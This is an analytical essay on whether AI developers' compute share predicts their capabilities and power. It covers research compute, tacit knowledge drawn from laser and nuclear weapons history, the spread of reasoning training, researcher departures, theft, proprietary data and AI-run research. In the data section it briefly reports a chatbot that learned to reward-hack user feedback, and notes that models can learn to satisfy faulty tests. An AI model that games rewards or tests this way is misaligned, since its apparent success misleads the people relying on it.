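Research requires both ideas and the compute to find out which of them work. With these exponents, the same researchers make software progress 2.8 times as fast when they have ten times as much research compute. The exponents are assumed rather than measured, but some dependence of this kind is hard to avoid.

It follows that a developer with a lot of research compute should find better methods, train efficient models with them, and have a large ν in a regression like the MIT team's. Part of the advantage that seems to come from techniques rather than compute would then come from compute used earlier. If so, the size of a developer's largest training run is a poor measure of its prospects, while its total research compute could still be a good one. Total research compute becomes a less reliable measure when techniques leak, because a competitor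 can then use a method without running the experiments that produced it.

### Where compute and capability ranks part

The current leaders are OpenAI and Anthropic. Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2026. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. Anthropic had 68 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, but its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If their compute has grown at the same rates as their spending, Anthropic had almost 90 percent of OpenAI's compute by November. The near tie in capability is about what one would expect from compute alone.

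In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist noticed that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic got to later. If that is right, OpenAI owed its lead in the meantime partly to a technique, and the advantage lasted about a year.

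Google is behind both companies despite its compute. Google DeepMind was using about a third more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, and its parent company owns far more. If its methods were equally good and effective compute grew fifteenfold a year, it should have been about a month ahead. But it was about two months behind: its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out in August. That three-month difference from the prediction corresponds to about a factor of two in efficiency, so Anthropic wouldn't need an extraordinary secret to explain it. A developer's best model also isn't always public. According to 机器之心, an internal Anthropic model scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2 in November on the company's version of the index.

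DeepSeek is the usual example of capability without much compute. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B using one-eleventh of the chip-hours, but DeepSeek is less efficient than Meta in the MIT table. The overcounted weights probably explain much of this discrepancy.

DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro is a less dramatic case. In April, CAISI estimated that it was eight months behind American models. If DeepSeek has a tenth of an American leader's compute, the average for top Chinese developers, equally efficient methods would leave it ten months behind. An eight-month lag would therefore require methods only about 1.6 times as efficient, while the two-month lag DeepSeek itself estimates would require methods about six times as efficient. Some of that advantage may have come from distilling American models, which would mean DeepSeek partly relied on other developers' compute.

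Epoch AI estimates that Meta's frontier lab was using almost as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, though the estimate is very uncertain. With equal methods, the lab should have been less than a month behind Anthropic. Meta was not at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index in October or November, but this is weak evidence that its methods were worse, because a developer one month behind would not be at the top either. The chip-hours behind Llama 3.1 405B are stronger evidence that Meta's methods were once a long way behind the best.

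xAI, now SpaceXAI, looks like an equally clear failure of compute if one counts only the largest training run. Grok 4 took about five times as many operations as OpenAI's GPT-5, which performed similarly. But xAI's total compute at the end of 2025 was the smallest of the five leading American developers', and by that measure it should have been more than four months behind OpenAI. The ranking by total compute was closer to the truth than the ranking by training run. This is what one would expect if research compute matters as much as Kaplan thinks, because a company that puts so much of a small total into one model has less left for experiments.

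When SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, it presumably expected to earn more from the rent than from using the chips itself. Better methods would make the same chips worth more to Anthropic, but so would more paying customers, and we can't tell from the price which did.

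## How long do know-how and skilled researchers keep a developer ahead?

A developer with better methods than its rivals stays ahead only until they learn those methods. Rivals can learn some methods by reading, since a formula or a piece of code works for anyone who has it. Other methods depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice or from colleagues. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* includes a definition by the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who call it knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". An advantage based on tacit knowledge could last even if the developer published every paper and rivals stole every document.

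### What lasers and bombs required

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), the classic study of tacit knowledge, traces how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in early 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

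In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. No one Collins spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Scientists twice described failing to learn from someone who had all the specifications but had never built the laser.

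Some of this was ordinary secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that its articles always proved it had built the laser but never told readers enough to build their own. But scientists also left out details because they didn't know they mattered. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a wire between a heavy capacitor and the top electrode. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and copied it. People working from a circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long, and their lasers didn't work.

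Experts could also believe that something mattered when it didn't. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A British group found such precision impossible and lost perhaps six months. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked.

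Collins thought the laser was probably an unusually good illustration, because the field was new and much of the skill went into visible equipment. In some cases the delay is far longer. For twenty years, no Western group matched Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal vibrates, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge (Collins, 2001, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*).

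MacKenzie and Spinardi looked for the same effect in nuclear weapons design. Their 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. Designers told them that a newcomer with the right background in physics needed five years to become useful. One had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design and found it impossible. The designers had an interest in saying so, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the case for testing is stronger if their skills can't be written down and must be kept up through practice.

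Early nuclear weapons programs provide independent historical evidence. In 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. With Stalin's full support, Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create the original. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, recalled that the stolen information had not substantially reduced the amount of experimental work. Britain had more than twenty people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and they later compiled a manual from memory, but Britain still needed five years to build its own. None of its team knew, for instance, how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium.

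Both countries also had to build an industry to produce the plutonium, so tacit knowledge accounts for only part of the delay. The delay was also temporary: France and China apparently had no one who had worked on an earlier country's bomb design, yet their first tests succeeded. Mackenzie and Spinardi concede in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that nothing in the research rules out someone building a crude device fairly quickly by taking short cuts.

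AI development resembles these cases only in part. A program copied to the same kind of chip behaves in nearly the same way, without depending on physical details such as the length of a wire. Researchers can also test many ideas in small, cheap experiments. The largest training runs are more like nuclear tests, because they are so expensive that few people get to learn from them. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), the most sought-after researchers have experience running enormous experiments and judgment about which ideas to pursue, neither of which a competitor can get from papers or code.

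Ioannis Antonoglou and Misha Laskin had that kind of judgment about reinforcement learning. They believed it was the next frontier but weren't sure that Google DeepMind would pursue it, so they left in 2024 to found a company. OpenAI soon showed that they were right about the method. Other researchers also left to pursue ideas that failed, but we hear less about them because they give fewer interviews.

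### How quickly reasoning training spread

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, and that the model became more accurate with more training and more time to think. It did not disclose the details of the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

DeepSeek had a preview of its own reasoning model online by late November 2024. On January 20, 2025, a little over four months after o1's debut, it published the weights of R1 and a paper on how it had trained the model. R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming.

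The central method is easy to describe. The model attempts the same problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed, which the laser builders rarely learned from articles. Within days, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the effect in a small model that solved number puzzles, at a reported cost of less than $30.

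DeepSeek apparently did this without the personal contact that the laser builders had needed. It already had a strong base model and engineers who knew how to train large networks, so it may have started with most of the necessary tacit knowledge. OpenAI had also shown that the approach was worth the effort. American information similarly gave the Soviet designers the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

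Four months probably understates how long the technique kept OpenAI ahead. The press reported on a precursor called Q* in November 2023, so OpenAI may have had the idea more than a year before R1 came out. DeepSeek also followed unusually fast. Anthropic took about a year, if nostalgebraist is right. Anthropic may have had other priorities, but publishing a recipe evidently doesn't let every competent developer catch up immediately.

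### What a few months of secrecy are worth

Suppose two developers have equal compute, but one learns every new method d years after the other. If methods improve by a factor of a each year, the leader's efficiency advantage is

a^d

With threefold yearly improvement, a delay of four months gives the leader an advantage of 1.4 times, and a delay of a year gives it an advantage of three times. To turn this into a lead in capability, let g be the yearly growth of effective compute, as before. The lead is

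T = d × ln(a) / ln(g)

If g is 15, a four-month delay produces a lead of about a month and a half, and a one-year delay produces one of about five months. The lead is shorter than the delay because the follower's compute keeps growing while it waits for the new methods.

By the same reasoning, to make up for having less compute, a developer would have to keep its methods secret long enough for a^d to equal its rival's compute advantage.

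| Rival's compute advantage | Delay needed if methods improve threefold a year | Delay needed if they improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4 months | 3 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 15 months |

OpenAI had about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, so Anthropic could have made up the difference with a lead of three or four months in know-how. A typical leading Chinese developer has a tenth of an American rival's compute and would have to stay one to two years ahead in methods to make up for it. If most techniques spread about as fast as reasoning training did, know-how can easily change the ranking of the leading American developers but is unlikely to put China ahead of the United States.

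The calculation assumes that all methods leak at the same speed, which they surely don't. A developer might keep a few valuable ones secret for years, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

Google DeepMind has tried to slow the spread of its know-how. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites an earlier Financial Times report that the lab had introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive generative AI papers. With threefold improvement, a full six-month delay would be worth about two and a half months of lead if competitors had no other way to learn the methods, but they can also hire the people who developed them.

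### What companies get when they hire researchers

In 2024, Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, along with part of the team from his start-up, Character.ai. Shazeer became a co-lead of Gemini, Google's main AI model, then left for OpenAI in June 2026. The sum is large for a small group of people, but Google agreed to pay SpaceX about as much to use 110,000 chips for just over two months.

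Zeki Data, which tracks the careers of 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies, gave Nolan figures on which companies are gaining staff. The figures come from public information and cover research and advanced engineering roles.

| Company | People hired for each one who left | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Share of people leaving DeepMind who went there |
|---|---|---|---|
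| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 14% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not given | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | – |

In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left. Zeki also found that specialists in language models and related systems made up 19.2 percent of the people who left DeepMind in the past year, but only 15.6 percent of those who joined, and called this a net loss. However, the number of these specialists at DeepMind didn't necessarily fall. If two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind hired about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost.

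DeepMind lost experienced researchers in 2026. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. In August, its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three senior colleagues to found a start-up. All eight researchers who wrote Google's 2017 transformer paper have left the company, according to The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips*.

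Groups like Jumper's may be more useful to a new employer than the same people hired separately. The British scientists at Los Alamos each went home knowing only the parts they had worked on, and Britain needed years of work to fill the gaps. A large training run also involves many specialists, so one famous researcher who leaves probably takes a small part of what the team knew.

It is hard to tell how much the departures have hurt Google. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) described Gemini 3.5 Pro as months behind schedule in August, but by October Google had Gemini 4 and was only about two months behind the leaders. Google presumably did most of the work on Gemini 4 before the summer's departures, so those departures may affect later models more.

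The companies that hired these people have had mixed results. Anthropic took the largest share of the people who left DeepMind and now has one of the two best public models. Meta took almost as large a share and had similar compute, but was not among the leaders this autumn. Anthropic's new staff may not have caused its success, since researchers like to join a company that is already winning, especially if they can get shares before it goes public.

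Secrecy may make it harder for a developer to keep the researchers who know its secrets. Zeki's researchers think that DeepMind's publication rules made it less attractive to scientists who wanted to publish. A former engineer also told Nolan that people who had joined a research lab were suddenly building products for Google.

### Does talent follow compute?

If researchers go where the chips are, compute share already reflects part of the advantage from talent. Dan Wang reports in Freedom Frequency that Chinese researchers move to the United States for higher pay, talented colleagues and access to much more compute. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* quotes Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August, explaining that researchers need "a lot of chips" to test new ideas at a large enough scale.

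The argument can be put in symbols. Let a developer's capability be

M = k × ln(C) + h × H

where C is its compute, H is the skill of its researchers, and k and h are how much each contributes. If skill partly follows compute, then H = r × ln(C) + u, where r is the strength of that link and u is whatever skill compute doesn't explain. Substituting gives

M = (k + h × r) × ln(C) + h × u

An analyst who compares only compute therefore captures its direct effect, k, and the part of the talent effect that follows compute, h × r, but misses h × u. Because of h × r, compute predicts capability better than its direct effect alone would suggest. But a government that buys chips gets h × r only if researchers come. Iraq bought key equipment for its nuclear program and, as Mackenzie and Spinardi point out, still needed time to develop the skills to run it.

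Even within one country, the link between a developer's compute and its ability to keep researchers can be weak. Google has an enormous supply of chips, yet researchers have left because they couldn't get enough of them. The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes several cases. Andrew Dai wanted to build models that understood images better, concluded that Google would never spare enough compute, and left to found the start-up Elorian. Dai said that in 2024 Google paused some research projects for about three months because of one large training run, and that some people abandoned their work.

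Researchers care about the chips they can use, and Google's search business, cloud customers and Gemini team all compete for the company's supply. Google says it has a rigorous process for directing compute to its most important priorities. Even if it does, a researcher with an unfashionable idea may be among the last to get chips.

Skilled researchers can also attract compute after they leave a developer. Google offered Anna Goldie more compute if she stayed. She declined, co-founded Ricursive Intelligence, raised $335 million, and says she obtained about as much compute as Google had offered. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion for a new company in its first funding round. In such cases the company hires researchers before it gets most of its chips, so its initial share of compute greatly understates its prospects. Some departing researchers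 join companies that rent their chips from Google.

People also leave developers for reasons that have little to do with chips. Several Google employees have publicly said that they resigned over the company's April 2026 agreement to let the US military use its technology. Working with limited compute can also teach researchers skills they wouldn't learn with plenty of it, and Dai looks for researchers with that experience. Chinese developers have had to work that way for years, so they may have more such people than their share of the world's chips would suggest.

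The argument that talent follows compute is stronger for countries than for companies. When a researcher moves from Google to Anthropic, u falls for Google and rises for Anthropic, but the United States keeps both the researcher and the chips. But according to Wang, China has more AI researchers than the United States, so talent and compute don't match closely even between countries.

### Theft and copying

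A developer can also lose its lead through theft, without losing any staff. Parrack warns that leading AI companies are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign government and would probably need help to do so. How much a thief gains depends on what was stolen.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without knowing how to train it, so the developer's lead in that model disappears almost at once. But the thief falls behind again when the developer releases a better model, unless they steal that one too. Distillation has a similar limit, since it copies much of what a model can do without revealing how its developer would build the next one.

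Stolen methods could have a more lasting effect, because a rival can use them in its own future models. They also take longer to put to use, though probably much less than the four years the Soviet Union needed, because a capable AI developer already has the chips and most of the skills. A developer without those might find a stolen training program about as useful as the laser builders found a circuit diagram.

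A developer that stole a perfect copy of a rival's model would still need compute to run it. With a tenth of the rival's chips, it could run only about a tenth as many instances at the same speed.

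## What can proprietary data do that compute cannot?

AI developers need data as well as chips and researchers, and they now train partly on data that their rivals can't simply download. Data that every developer has, like a published algorithm, gives none of them an advantage over the others, but enough proprietary data might make up for a smaller share of compute.

### Where data enters the scaling law

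Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text. They fitted the results with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the model's loss, N its number of weights, and D the number of tokens it trains on. E is 1.69, the part of the loss that nothing can remove. The second term is the loss that comes from having a limited number of weights, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. The third is the loss that comes from learning on a limited amount of text, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Doubling the weights removes 21 percent of the second term, and doubling the text removes 18 percent of the third.

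Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer can spend compute on a larger model or on more text. If it has no more text, the developer can only increase N, and the loss cannot fall below E + B / D^β, where E, B and β are fitted constants. The simpler scaling law in compute alone has no such floor because it assumes that the supply of text grows with the model.

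Hoffmann and colleagues' own model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives these losses for it and for three variants:

| Model | Compute | Loss from model size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Ten times the weights | 10 | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.891 |
| Ten times the text | 10 | 0.083 | 0.086 | 1.859 |
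| Infinitely many weights | infinite | 0 | 0.163 | 1.853 |

For a model the size of Chinchilla, ten times as much training text helps almost as much as making the model infinitely large. If a rival has a model that size and twice as much text, a developer can match it with a model 3.5 times as large, which also costs about 3.5 times as much to run. If the rival has more than 13 times as much text, no amount of compute is enough to match it.

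These numbers are only illustrative. Epoch AI tried to replicate the fit in *Chinchilla scaling* and found that results based on the original estimates may need revising, though it considers this kind of formula the most useful of the three approaches Hoffmann and colleagues tried. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further one extrapolates to larger training runs. The numbers also depend on the type of text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to results from C4, a collection of web pages, and with those values the part of Chinchilla's loss that comes from limited text would be about half as large.

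### Running out of text

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while the compute developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. A developer that runs out of new text can train on the same text again, but the gains fade quickly after four passes, according to earlier work cited in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026). Up to that point, repetition was nearly harmless.

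Kim and colleagues, at Stanford, tested how well models could perform with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of training text. With standard methods, making more passes over the text or adding weights eventually made the models worse, because the models fitted the text too closely. The team got better results by penalizing large weights up to 30 times as heavily as usual and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that standard methods would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well, even with infinite compute. In these small experiments, compute and better methods could therefore replace about four fifths of the text, but the models' prediction error still levelled off as compute increased.

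A compute advantage matters less when developers are all short of text. Suppose two developers both train on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, one with a model of Chinchilla's size and the other with a model ten times as large. The larger model's loss is 0.045 lower. If both models were a hundred times as large but trained on the same text, the gap would be 0.009. A developer with additional proprietary text could then train a better model than a rival with far more chips.

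### Data that rivals can't download

Companies with popular services have records of how people use them, such as which chatbot answers they like and which products they click on. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chatbot partly to produce answers that users would mark with a "Love" reaction, then tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each. A moderate version got 9.7 percent more "Love" reactions than the baseline, and an aggressive one got 28 percent more. But the training mainly changed the chatbot's personality, and the aggressive version showed signs of reward hacking, meaning it had learned to earn the reward in ways that did not improve its answers.

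User records can also go out of date. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a language model that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. The system as a whole increased orders credited to its suggestions by 10.3 percent. In a separate ten-day test, daily retraining on users' latest clicks raised the click rate. A competitor that stole Taobao's records once would soon be working with old data. Both studies are good evidence that user records make a product more popular or profitable, but neither shows that they make a general-purpose model more capable.

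Some companies sell records of how people behave and work. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes an app founder who asked a friend at DeepSeek for advice on technology trends. The friend suggested selling the app's data instead of making products. Records of users' behavior sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each (about $150 to $450), and a complete record of someone doing a complex job can sell for around 10,000 yuan.

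Developers also buy tasks and training environments for reinforcement learning. An environment is a simulated workplace or program in which a model practices, with a way of scoring the result. iFeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on people who train AI models, explains why developers need experts. A computer can check whether code runs, but it has no objective test for a good financial analysis or advertisement. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed grading standards. Recruiters have offered lawyers $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

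Most of this data comes from specialist vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. The best evidence that it works comes from how developers choose vendors. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) reports that Chinese developers run ablations, comparing models trained with and without a vendor's data, and permanently drop vendors whose data doesn't help. Some of the data is worthless. On one 5-million-yuan order that passed through layers of subcontractors, only the first 5 percent was careful work and the rest was padding. Developers keep their ablation results private, so outsiders know that some purchased data improves models but not by how much.

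Archives are a third source. Books made up 30 percent of Chinchilla's training mix, and their owners can license them to one developer or to many. Mercor has begun buying the internal records of failed or acquired start-ups, including code, emails, chat messages and video meetings. Sina's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026) reports offers of up to several hundred thousand dollars for such records. Buyers who offer these prices expect the records to be useful, but that is weaker evidence than a measured improvement in a model.

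### What police cameras did for Chinese software companies

Governments hold some records that no private company could collect. Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said in 2019 that government agencies controlled 80 percent of the country's data. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman studied whether access to such data helped Chinese face recognition companies develop commercial products.

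A company that wins a police contract may get surveillance video to train on, but it also gets money, a reputation and political connections. To isolate the effect of the data, Beraja and colleagues compared companies that all had police contracts. They called a contract data-rich if the local area had more high-resolution surveillance cameras per person than the median at the time. In their sample, 387 companies had a data-rich first contract and 532 had a data-scarce one.

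They then counted each company's commercial software releases before and after its first contract. In simplified form, their model is

y = β₁ × T × Data + β₂ × T + α + γ + ε

Here y is the company's total number of commercial products so far, T marks how long before or after the contract that count falls, and Data is 1 for a data-rich contract and 0 otherwise. The terms α and γ remove differences between periods and between companies, and ε is the remaining error. The coefficient β₂ measures the change that followed any police contract, and β₁ measures the additional change that followed a data-rich one.

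Three years after a data-scarce contract, companies had released an estimated 5.8 more commercial products. A data-rich contract added another 1.9 (95 percent interval roughly 0.8 to 2.9), equal to 20.2 percent of the companies' output before the contract. Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 more products for government customers, an increase of 51.9 percent, so serving the state did not crowd out commercial work.

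The companies with data-rich contracts were older and better funded, which could have explained the difference, but controlling for age, funding and earlier output hardly changed the result. The two groups' output had also followed similar trends before the contracts, and the result held when the team excluded contracts from Beijing and Shanghai. The evidence is weaker in two respects, because the number of cameras is only a rough measure of the video each company received, and the number of products is a poor measure of how well they work.

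The study concerns face recognition, not language models. A face recognition system needs many images of the same people from different angles, which police cameras record. Language models learn from much more varied material, and government records might help them a great deal in medicine or tax law but very little in programming. Even so, the study is good evidence that a state can give its companies an advantage that would not show up in a count of chips.

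### Can compute make its own data?

A developer with plenty of chips can have models write new training data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes between training runs limited by compute, by data and by model size. It describes synthetic text as a way to use extra compute when fresh text is scarce.

Using compute to make training examples works best when a program can check the results, as one did when DeepSeek trained R1. Each new example then takes compute but almost no human labor, so a developer with ten times the compute can make ten times as many.

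However, the checks can be wrong. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, and Huxiu reports that 59.4 percent of the 138 problems examined had serious flaws. A model trained on such problems may learn to satisfy a faulty test.

Synthetic data still depends on people when no program can check the answer. If a lawyer spends five hours writing a task and its grading standard at $400 an hour, the developer pays $2,000 once and can then use another model to grade any number of attempts. Compute lets the developer get more use out of the lawyer's work, but doesn't replace it. Compute also can't supply facts that the model has no way to find out. For example, a model can't learn how last year's patients responded to a new drug by rewriting a medical textbook.

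Distillation gives a developer data made with a competitor's compute, and American companies may benefit from it as well as Chinese ones. In July 2026 China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

### Does data follow compute?

Data vendors sell mostly to the developers with the most money, who also have the most compute. The data vendor Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from companies that develop AI models (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). Its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But $614 million is about 6 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. A developer that can afford to compete on compute can also afford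 this data, so the data probably does little to change the ranking of the leading American developers.

Proprietary data does more to help Chinese developers, because they can buy it from many of the vendors that supply American ones. People's Daily Online's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in* (2026), citing the New York Post, reports that four companies that prepare data for leading American developers also work for Chinese ones. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. That is a little under half of what model developers were paying Mercor alone in early 2026, at an annual rate.

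Huxiu gives a lower figure for China, putting the country's entire budget for advanced training data at no more than about 2 billion yuan, or $300 million. The Forbes estimate may be higher because it covers a broader category of services. On either figure, Chinese developers are well behind in data spending as well as in compute, but they face no barrier to catching up on data spending comparable to the export controls on chips.

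*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that the United States restricts chips while ignoring data, and could use existing law to stop sales of training data to Chinese developers. The vendors might not lose much, since one of them got only about 2 percent of its second-quarter revenue from China. But The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an Asian office next year and wants Chinese developers as customers. If Washington did ban the sales, Chinese developers would have to rely more on domestic vendors such as UniPat, a company less than a year old that was reportedly seeking investment in September at a valuation of $2.5 billion.

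User records are only loosely tied to compute. The companies that collect the most chatbot conversations also need a lot of inference compute, since serving a billion people takes an enormous number of chips. But companies that hold records of shopping or office work may never have trained a large model. Government records have the weakest connection to compute, since a state can collect them without AI chips and choose which companies may use them.

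Among developers of general-purpose models, then, better data seems more likely to go to those with more compute than to make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage. Compute share is a much worse proxy for power in specialized fields such as face recognition, where a police force may hold the most useful data.

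## Does compute matter more once AI does the work and the research?

The best argument for using compute share as a proxy for power is that more compute lets a developer run more copies of its model. A developer with ten times its rival's compute gets a model that is only somewhat better, and the rival can narrow even that gap by copying, hiring or buying data. But the developer can also run ten times as many copies. If AI does a growing part of the world's work, the number of copies may matter more for power than a small difference in quality.

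### Compute as labor

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the number of AI workers that an actor can run as

N = A × K / c

where K is the compute it uses for running models, c is the compute that one worker needs, and A is the efficiency of its algorithms. If two actors' models are equally efficient, A and c cancel out, and the actor with nine times as much inference compute has nine times as many workers. The same advantage improves a single model by only about a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

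Parrack relies on this difference to argue that the United States can slow its frontier research for safety without losing its advantage over China. Theft or copying could erase a research lead of a few months. With nine times China's compute, however, the US could run about nine times as many AI workers even if the two countries' models were equally good. Parrack thinks that would be enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker and still outnumber China's AI workers everywhere else.

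Parrack calls nine to one something of a floor. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the US has 9. China puts half of its unit into research, and the US spends the same amount on research. The ratio of what they have left for deployment is

(9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 17

This figure depends on how China divides its compute. If China put only a fifth into research and the US matched it, the ratio would be 11. The figure also depends on the US needing only one research program the size of China's. If five American developers each matched China's entire research compute, the ratio would be 13. Memory bandwidth is a better measure for running models, and if the calculation started from Pilz and Khan's bandwidth ratio of 6.2 to one, the US would have about 11 times as much left for deployment as China.

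American companies, not the government, hold most of this compute. The US could run its full AI workforce only by taking chips away from advertising and other work.

The same reasoning applies within a country. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies run their own models with 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. If that is even roughly right, the companies can get far more work done with a model than ordinary users can, even after releasing it to the public.

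### How much faster can a compute-rich developer do research?

AI workers can also do AI research. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart could do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. This is close to the square-root rule that Gan (2026) assumes in *Agreements Have a Clock*, under which four times the research compute doubles the pace of research and 3.5 times makes it 1.87 times as fast.

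The formula that Tadepalli uses, labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, comes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt and separates two ways of using the extra chips. The results below follow from its exponents, but neither Parrack nor Tadepalli published them. If the developer uses its extra chips only for experiments, and its research staff stays the same, its relative speed is

3.5^0.45 = 1.76

If AI does all the research labor, and the number of AI researchers also grows 3.5-fold, the relative speed is

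3.5^0.55 × 3.5^0.45 = 3.5

Compute matters more as AI takes over the research. Suppose both developers have equally large human staffs, and AI does half of the research labor at the smaller one. The larger developer then has 2.25 times as much total labor and works 2.7 times as fast. If AI does nine tenths of the labor at the smaller developer, the larger one works 3.4 times as fast.

These figures assume that ten researchers discover ten times as much as one, but researchers often duplicate each other's work. To account for this, Whitfill and Wu raise total research effort to a power λ, which is less than 1 if there is duplication. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does the same. The table applies three illustrative values of λ to a 3.5-fold compute advantage.

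| Use of the extra compute | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments only | 1.76 | 1.48 | 1.33 |
| Experiments and AI researchers | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.87 |

Parrack's figure of 1.9 is therefore consistent with AI doing all the research labor and much of that labor being duplicated. It is also close to the result for an all-human staff that duplicates no work. Under the same assumptions, a developer with a tenfold advantage, the average that Pilz and Khan found, would work between 1.7 and 10 times as fast.

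A difference in speed can compound. If the slower developer improves its methods threefold a year, a developer working 1.9 times as fast improves its methods eightfold, so its efficiency advantage grows by a factor of 2.7 every year. If their methods were equally good, a constant compute ratio would give only a constant lead.

Leaks would keep the advantage from growing that quickly. In Gan's model, which is a scenario rather than an estimate, a follower six months behind initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. The leader also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. In Whitfill and Wu's equation for algorithmic progress, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, a constant advantage in research effort eventually gives a constant advantage in efficiency instead of a growing one.

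### Evidence from Anthropic

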